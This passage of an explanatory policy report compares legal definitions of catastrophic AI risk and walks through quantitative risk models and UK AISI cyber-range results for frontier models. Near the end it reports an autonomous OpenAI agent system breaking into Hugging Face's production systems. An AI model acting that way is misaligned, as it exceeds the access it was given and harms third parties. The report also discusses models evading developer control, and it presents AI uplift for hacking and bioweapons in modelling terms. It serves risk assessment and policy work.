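The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a chance today qualifies even if any attack is two years away. A court might well decide that "imminent" requires more. If Congress wants the disaster itself to be close, specifying a number of days or months would be safer.

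Unlike the state definitions, the bill also weighs risks against benefits. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside reviewers to assess whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The reviewers would have to consider the probability and size of both, which requires at least a rough estimate of expected harm. A company can meet its duties under state law without publishing such an estimate.

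The bill's preemption clause would block certain state rules for AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

### The same event with a different burden of proof

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds are familiar. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft calls this an "imminent enumerated risk" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety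 Bill, Politico Reports*). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report one to the Commerce Department.

In Politico's summary, this list is shorter than California's and includes no chemical or nuclear weapons. But the summary doesn't limit cyberattacks to those a model carries out unsupervised, so the hospital gang's attack might qualify.

Most of the anger was about procedure. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal court first. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the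 developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic called the wording that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

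So two bills with nearly the same numbers can lead to opposite results for the same model. Suppose the official's experts put the chance of a qualifying attack between 1% and 20%, and can't narrow it further. That estimate might be enough to support an order that courts review with some deference, but she would find it much harder to win if she had to prove her case from scratch. Estimates of AI risk are usually about this vague, so whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose.

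### Europe's broader definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability test is closer to a general threshold than anything in the American texts, although it compares models with each other and not with people.

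The code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply, defines the harmful events. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For weapons and hacking, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they can do. The hospital attack easily falls within these risks, regardless of who supervised whom.

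| Part of the definition | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | California's law in force; New York's and parts of Illinois's start January 1, 2027 | Bill, not enacted | Act's duties for these models apply; code voluntary |
| Actor | The model, or unnamed people it helps | Same | Malicious actors, or the model |
| Act | Help with mass-casualty weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same, plus help with cyber weapons | Weapons attacks or accidents, large cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
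| Scale | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | Same, without share-price losses | "Significant" impact, no figure |
| Time window | None | "Present or impending" for emergency orders | None |
| AI's contribution | Material | Material | Enabling the harm |
| Comparison without the model | Excludes public information from sources other than foundation models | Same exclusion; weapons help must not be publicly available | Significantly lower barriers or greater damage |

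A definition without figures is harder to evade in borderline cases, since a company can't argue that a disaster would stop at 49 victims. It is also harder to enforce, because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "significant". American lawmakers set a threshold that a court can apply after a disaster, while the European text is more useful to the official, who has to choose what to test beforehand.

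### Compute as an entry test

Before any of these definitions apply, a model has to be covered. The American texts set the line at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and later modifications such as fine-tuning. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for each token, on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, so it counts as a frontier model. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it doesn't count, though users probably wouldn't notice a difference between the two.

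Koessler and colleagues' criticism that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk has some force here. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers at a fraction of the original cost. California's legislature more or less conceded this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require more legislation.

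Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a company can calculate compute before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend any changes. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A hacking test does poorly on all three criteria because nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

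The state laws mostly require paperwork, so wrongly flagging a safe model does little harm. Missing a dangerous one is worse, especially under the FRONTIER Act, which allows emergency orders only against frontier models. An order against one model would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs, including some that would otherwise be missed.

The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though they are supposed to set it where it captures the models that present catastrophic risk. If dangerous abilities come to take less compute to train, as they probably will, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. The EU's threshold is more flexible. A developer whose model exceeds the AI Act's 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, can argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply the same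 rules to a model below the threshold.

The American laws also set a low bar for generality, though they don't use AGI as a test. A frontier model has to be a foundation model, which means that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs viral proteins would therefore fall outside these laws at any amount of compute, even though specialised biology models worry some experts.

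### What the companies measure

Since the state laws leave the thresholds to developers, much depends on the companies' own wording. The three best-known frameworks approach the same harms differently:

| Framework | Biological and chemical harm | Cyber harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("High" level) | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws |
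| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 (lower level) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | No formal threshold |

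OpenAI and Anthropic specify the actor, which the state laws do not. Both describe somebody with a basic technical education, and each has a higher threshold for more advanced threats. OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by an ability, while Google DeepMind uses an outcome.

The hospital model plausibly meets OpenAI's cyber threshold once a test shows it can reliably find and exploit flaws in old server software. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the assessor must also consider how much extra harm would follow. That might be very little if hospitals had already replaced their old servers, even though the model's ability would be the same.

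The wording can also produce the opposite disagreement. A cheap model that is mediocre at hacking might never automate an attack on a well-defended target. But if it helped tens of thousands of petty criminals who previously gave up when they hit an error, the additional harm could be severe.

The two verdicts can also differ after a rival's release. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If another company publishes an equally helpful model, OpenAI's model still exceeds the threshold, but the additional harm from releasing it may have fallen almost to zero. A baseline that includes rivals' releases is a better guide to what one release would change. However, ten companies could then each release a dangerous model and truthfully report that it added little to the risk from the other nine.

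A threshold defined by outcome is closer to what the laws define and to what the public cares about. But applying it requires estimating the number of attackers and the state of everyone's defences, which gives a company more room to explain away a bad result. Testers can check before release whether a system meets a threshold defined by ability. When people with a commercial interest in the answer must decide within a few weeks, the ability threshold seems safer as the trigger, with the estimate of harm deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

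OpenAI does use outcomes earlier, when it chooses which abilities to track. It looks for risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are far lower. A developer that relied only on a framework like OpenAI's could therefore miss risks that California law treats as catastrophic.

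### Categories that came and went

The lists have changed quickly. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, leaving it to other company policies, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the EU's code covers but the American definitions don't. A persuasive model could therefore trigger a formal assessment at one company but not at another.

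Google DeepMind also changed how it defines a cyber threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model met the threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. The September version replaced this test with one based on additional expected harm at severe scale. The earlier test was cruder, but an outsider could conceivably measure it.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The February 2026 version has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher threshold now refers to weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Neither version set a formal threshold for hacking. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it said the policy hadn't required the decision.

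## How does a test result become a judgement about a real event?

Suppose the hospital model solves 70% of the tasks on a hacking test. The official can't tell from that score alone how likely a criminal group is to shut down a twenty-hospital network next year. She also needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with a probability for each step. The nuclear industry has long estimated the risk of accidents this way, and researchers have recently started to adapt the method to AI.

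The official first describes the event and lists the steps it requires. She finds the steps where attackers now fail and tests whether the AI helps them succeed. Then she estimates how much the AI changes the chance of the whole event, and adjusts that estimate for who can use the model and how well hospitals can defend themselves.

### Listing the steps

The hospital event needs only a time limit, such as the next year. To carry it out, the five criminals must get into the network, stay there unnoticed, take control of the records system, lock the records, and keep them locked for a week while the hospitals try to restore them.

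An official concerned with more than hospitals also has to choose which events to model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, classifies cyberattacks by actor, target and type of attack. Its example categories produce 560 combinations. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), cuts the list to nine by dropping near-duplicates, unrealistic pairings such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid, and attacks in which the researchers expected AI to make little difference.

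It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but two experts estimating the same small step may be imagining different attacks. Their combined estimates may then describe an attack that no one could carry out.

Including unnecessary steps also lowers the estimate. If the official added two steps that the criminals don't need, each with an 80% chance of success, her estimate would fall by more than a third, although the hospital would be no safer. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't essential, and try not to count the same failure twice.

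### Why the probabilities multiply

Here are some invented numbers for the hospital attack. Each probability applies only to attackers who have already completed the steps above it.

| Step | Chance of success | Attempts still going, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.8 | 800 |
| Stay unnoticed | 0.8 | 640 |
| Take control of the records system | 0.1 | 64 |
| Lock the records | 0.8 | 51 |
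| Keep them locked for a week | 0.8 | 41 |

About 41 attempts in 1,000 succeed, or 4%. The probabilities multiply because each step removes a share of the attempts that remain:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.04

If the AI raises the chance of taking control of the records system from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to about 20%. If it instead raises the chance of getting into the network from 0.8 to 0.95, the attack succeeds only about 5% of the time. Even an AI that made the four easier steps certain would raise the figure to just 10%. A model that is excellent at the steps criminals can already do may therefore add less risk than one that is only fairly good at the step they usually fail.

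Improvements also reinforce each other. Raising the chance of getting in from 0.8 to 0.95 adds less than one percentage point to the overall chance of success while the records system remains hard to control. Once the AI has raised the chance of controlling that system to 0.5, the same improvement adds almost four points. Testing the two abilities separately could easily miss this effect.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an exact result even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, criminals who can take control of a records system are probably good at locking records too. If 40% of all criminal groups could lock the records, but 80% of the groups that take control of the system could, the calculation should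 use 80%. Using 40% would halve the estimate.

Some steps can be completed in more than one way. Suppose there are two independent ways to take control of the records system, each works 10% of the time, and the criminals can try both. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds nearly doubles to about 8%. A test that covers only one route would make the step look harder than it is. But if the criminals have time for only one attempt, their chance of completing the step stays at 10%, because they have to pick one route.

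### Testing the step that stops people

Most attackers in the example fail to take control of the records system, so the official should spend most of her testing budget on that step. The most direct test is an uplift study. She recruits people with roughly the criminals' skills, gives half of them the model and the other half the tools that criminals already have, and counts how many in each half take control of a realistic copy of the system. The two numbers she needs are the success rates without and with the model, which might be 10% and 50%.

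Uplift studies are expensive, and each covers a single model that may be out of date by the time the results arrive. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks instead, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. It looks for benchmarks that other researchers accept, that the best models are not yet close to completing, and whose tasks resemble the step in question.

Murray and colleagues rely on experts to link benchmark scores to real events, because a score isn't a probability of anything outside the benchmark. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five, from easy to hard. For each task, they ask the experts how likely a given criminal group would be to complete a particular step with a model's help if that were the hardest task the model could solve more than nine times out of ten. For the records system, the experts' typical answers might be 10%, 15%, 25%, 45%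 and 60%. When a new model comes out, the official finds the hardest task it can solve that reliably and reads off the probability, without assembling the experts again.

Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their differences and revise their answers. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every parameter from the experts' ranges and combines the values into one estimate of the risk. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible risks.

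Murray and colleagues put nine cybersecurity experts through this process for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other scenarios, they used language models to simulate the experts' answers, which one human reviewed. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the language models' probabilities for the steps were similar to the experts', but their estimates of how many attackers and attempts and how much damage AI would add were lower.

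The estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. This evidence is weakened by the choice of scenarios, because the team had already dropped attacks in which it expected AI to help little. The team also had no suitable benchmark for tricking employees, so it extrapolated from tests of other hacking skills. It advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The exercise is more useful for finding disagreements. The human experts differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about whether a step would succeed.

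Anterola and colleagues found that existing biology tests concentrate on planning and written knowledge, where the best models already score near the top of the scale. Few tests cover the practical stages where they think an attacker is most likely to fail. A company that reports another high score on a knowledge test may have shown only that its model raises an attacker's chance of success at an easier step from, say, 0.8 to 0.95.

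### From probability to expected harm

The official also needs to know how often people will try and how much damage they will do. Anterola and colleagues combine these in a simple formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

added harm = expected harm with the AI − expected harm without it

For several kinds of attack, they calculate the added harm for each and sum the results.

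Suppose five groups try the hospital attack each year, and each success causes $100 million in losses. Without the model, each attempt has a 4% chance of success, so the expected annual loss is about $20 million. With the model, the chance rises to 20% and the expected loss to about $102 million, an increase of $82 million. If the model also leads five more groups to try, the total increase is about $184 million.

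These figures assume that anyone can use the model through a public service. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access. If vetting customers prevented 90% of the misuse, the factor would be 0.1 and the added harm would fall from $184 million to about $18 million. Downloadable weights could have a factor above 1, because people can copy them and remove the safeguards.

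Better defences lower the chance that an attack succeeds. If hospitals used the same model to find flaws in their own systems, and this halved the criminals' chance of getting into the network, an AI-assisted attack's chance of success would fall from 20% to 10%.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime as a whole costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year. Most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to defenders. This omission matters because about $50 billion of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Excluding all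 of that harm would still leave about $18 billion.

The $68 billion would be hard to check against crime statistics because it is about 14% of the starting estimate, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

An expected loss of $1 billion a year also isn't the same as California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The expected loss could come from a million frauds that cost $1,000 each, or from a one-in-ten chance each year of a single $10 billion disaster. Most of the $68 billion resembles the many small frauds more than the single disaster. An official applying the state's definition should therefore keep the chance of a very large incident separate from the yearly total.

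### Epidemics caused by lone attackers

The most detailed public estimate of this kind concerns biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a narrow event: one person, or a group of up to five with no direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti is a researcher at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. His model multiplies six parameters:

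- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, for example by avoiding detection;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He compares today's risk with a future in which AI passes two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the other, a panel of national-security judges gives a satisfactory rating to attack plans that people made with AI's help. He assumes that companies add no further safeguards.

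| Parameter (today → with AI) | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside ideal conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year (multiplied by hand) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

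Righetti's figures imply that AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.16% to 1.1%. This comes from about 0.008 expected releases a year today and 0.057 with AI, each with a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. The calculation treats his figures of 67% and 26% as the share of people who succeed. His text defines them that way and the arithmetic supports it, but his tables label them as the share who would be "caught or stopped". If the table labels were correct, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2.7%.

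In Righetti's published result, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This result comes from a simulation, so multiplying by hand only approximates it. His published expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. The approximation is poor for deaths, since multiplying his probabilities by his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives nearly twice as many. His published figures are medians, and a few enormous epidemics raise an average much more than a median. On his assumptions, the average increase could therefore be well above 12,000 deaths a year.

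In the model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are graduates and others, who Righetti thinks are less likely to try than biology PhDs. In the hand calculation, PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's risk but only about a fifth of the risk with AI.

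As in the hospital example, the parameters reinforce each other. If only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share willing to try rises to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. If both happen, it exceeds 100,000. Righetti also estimates that about a third of those who put in one month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. An AI that helps only the most patient people would therefore add much less risk than one that helps within a few months, and a trial should last about as long as most attackers would keep trying.

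The willingness to try is probably the weakest input, because nobody has ever carried out such an attack, so Righetti looks at cases that seem comparable. Americans have made about 32 publicly listed attempts to assassinate a president in 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year. Known attempts to obtain biological and similar weapons suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million a year among science graduates. Some of the experts he surveyed gave figures thousands of times higher, which he suspects resulted from misunderstandings. He settles on 0.03 for graduates today, but allows for a value ten times higher or lower.

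The final ranges are correspondingly wide. With AI, Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the range for deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their combined median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement with Righetti is only partly independent because they had read a draft with Righetti's numbers. Among the six experts alone, the median for deaths rose less, from 5,000 to 7,000.

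An epidemic of this size would easily exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The legal question would be whether an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the annual risk is "material". The law sets no figure for this, but a regulator and a company could at least argue about a specific number and the inputs that produced it.

### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

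The same calculation can also run in reverse, from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps: decide how much risk is acceptable, build the risk model, and find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold.

Suppose the government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a hospital shutdown by more than ten percentage points. In the invented example, five groups with a 4% chance each cause at least one shutdown in about 19% of years, so a model may raise that figure to at most 29%. The total reaches 29% when each group's chance is about 6.6%. If nothing else changes, this happens when the AI raises a group's chance of taking control of the records system from 10% to 16%. The company could use that 16% as its capability threshold.

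An uplift study would need several hundred volunteers per group to distinguish 16% from 10% with reasonable confidence. If the government allowed only one extra percentage point, the capability threshold would be 10.6%, and the study would need tens of thousands per group. Calculations like this can show that a limit is too strict to test.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and the hospital example shows why. If five more groups try because of the model's reputation, the yearly chance of a shutdown rises from 19% to 34%, which exceeds the limit even if the model gives the criminals no real help. No capability test would detect this increase, and the official can only guess how many groups will try. She also has to consider expert judgement, the model's benefits, and any reasons to distrust the estimate.

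There are still good reasons to state an acceptable level of risk. A company that asks only whether its model could contribute to a disaster, not how likely that is, may set needlessly strict capability thresholds. It may also accept far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

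But the company would have a new incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to bias the overall estimate.

Other industries' risk limits vary, so they don't offer an obvious number to copy. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The extra risk in Righetti's scenario is thousands of times greater than the loosest of these limits. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the limits cover a single installation and AI may bring greater benefits, but a government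 that accepted Righetti's estimate would have to explain why it tolerated so much more risk from AI.

Anterola and colleagues also make limited use of their harm estimates. They propose that a company should add safeguards once its model can complete an entire simulated attack on a company network, within a fixed token limit, at a rate distinguishable from zero. The estimates help explain why this ability matters, but revising them would not change the threshold. The threshold may be more sensitive than intended, because one success is always enough to meet it under the statistical rule they chose, although they don't want a single lucky run to decide the matter.

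### Systems that don't exist yet

By the time the official finishes her assessment, the company may be training a stronger model. Conditional estimates help a government prepare for that model. Righetti's figures describe what would follow if a future AI passed certain tests, so the government can decide how to respond before any model passes them. SaferAI's experts also estimate the effect of a model solving tasks that no current model can solve.

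A company also needs a safety margin, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the threshold for controlling the records system is 16%, the model gains two percentage points a month, and the safeguards take two months to build. The company then has to start building them at 12%. But it would struggle to distinguish 12% from the 10% that criminals manage without the model, so it needs an earlier warning.

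Partial progress can give an early warning. If a simulated attack has 32 steps and a model can't recover from a mistake, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. So as per-step reliability rises, complete attacks stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. On one such test, Anthropic's models went from no complete runs in ten to six in ten between February and April 2026, although the average number of steps they completed had been rising for months. A company that based its safety margin on the number of steps completed would have had more time to prepare.

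The margin should also allow for improvements after release. Models do better on the same simulated attack when testers let them use more tokens, with no sign yet of a limit, so attackers may get further as computing becomes cheaper.

Forecasts become less useful the further ahead they extend. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, experts disagreed more about a model's effect when the hardest task it could solve was more difficult. Google DeepMind has also said that it is hard to set thresholds for capabilities far beyond the current frontier. An official could reasonably set detailed thresholds for the next generation of models and, for later generations, commit only to a date for setting them. But she should still consider harms that could occur after that period. Koessler and colleagues note that a one-year window fits a company's planning cycle but would exclude a biological attack that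 takes several years to prepare.

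## Did dangerous abilities arrive before agreement on AGI?

People who want to ask about events instead of AGI predict that officials will recognise particular dangerous abilities while experts still disagree about AGI. They would be wrong if experts argued just as long about whether a model could hack a network, or if the dangerous abilities appeared only after everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The events of 2026 test this prediction fairly well. Of the three abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to watch, the evidence is clearest for hacking and least clear for virology, while automated AI research is harder to connect to a single event.

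### A simulated company network

The best public record of AI models' hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones (TLO), simulates a company network of about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The model starts with no passwords and has to reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

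AISI's paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released at the end of that period, averaged 16 steps and never completed the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two months later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it that month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed the attack on industrial equipment, which the first version had failed to do, in 3 of 10 attempts.

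| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TLO | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | TLO | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in a later report) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | TLO | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | TLO | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that score close together, but luck can't explain the results in the last two rows. A model that finishes a quarter of its runs would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have had a small chance of success.

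Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike TLO, Zero Energy has no weak route that its designers planted for models to find, and its security controls are stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models got in without human help in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

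The test conditions still favored the models somewhat. AISI turned off their cyber safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what someone could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have. However, AISI describes the results as a floor, because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

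These results made some recent expert opinion out of date. In June, the benchmark *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that the best systems were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed hidden weaknesses, and their results varied a lot from run to run. Its simulated networks differ from Zero Energy's, so the comparison is loose, but after GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row, that conclusion mostly no longer holds for undefended networks. The benchmark also found that models left warning signs when they faced defences, which Zero Energy didn't test.

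The prediction did well on the narrow question of ability. In February no model could finish an attack on a weakly protected network, and by November a model could reliably break into a better-protected network. AISI established both facts without taking a view on AGI.

### The response to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited access to selected organisations. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes this arrangement, Project Glasswing, as a security-testing alliance that included rival AI labs.

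People disagreed about how dangerous Mythos was, and governments wanted somebody other than Anthropic to check. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had to determine whether Mythos was a significant advance in cyber capabilities and, if so, where the risk lay. AISI had given older models the same tests, so it could compare them with Mythos. Within the month, it reported that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

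The hospital official could have used that answer to ask which hospitals in her region counted as weakly defended, and started with those. It's hard to imagine an institute settling in a month whether Mythos was AGI, or what she would have done differently if it had.

Other governments reacted to the same ability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform cyberattack and cyberdefence within months. The chair of the G20's financial stability board and China's top intelligence official expressed similar worries (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Software companies began to issue security fixes at record rates. In October alone, the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws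 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

None of these steps required anyone to call Mythos AGI. But agreeing on the ability didn't settle how to handle it. Anthropic limited Mythos to its partners while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, although AISI had found the two models comparable, as Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30. OpenAI may have trusted its safeguards more or expected less harm. A hacking score can't determine which company was right, because they disagreed about access and defences.

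By November the companies' choices had moved closer together. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal, and AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI still released the model publicly, with tighter safeguards, and reserved a more permissive version for security professionals it had vetted. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded under the title *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which again refers to the specific ability.

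A government that waited for NVIDIA's chief executive or OpenAI's president to announce AGI would not have acted until September, five months after the alarm about Mythos.

### What happened outside the tests

A model that can break into a simulated network hasn't yet hurt anyone, so the next step is to look for damage to real systems.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company didn't know whose system it was and reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it "an unprecedented cyber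 incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

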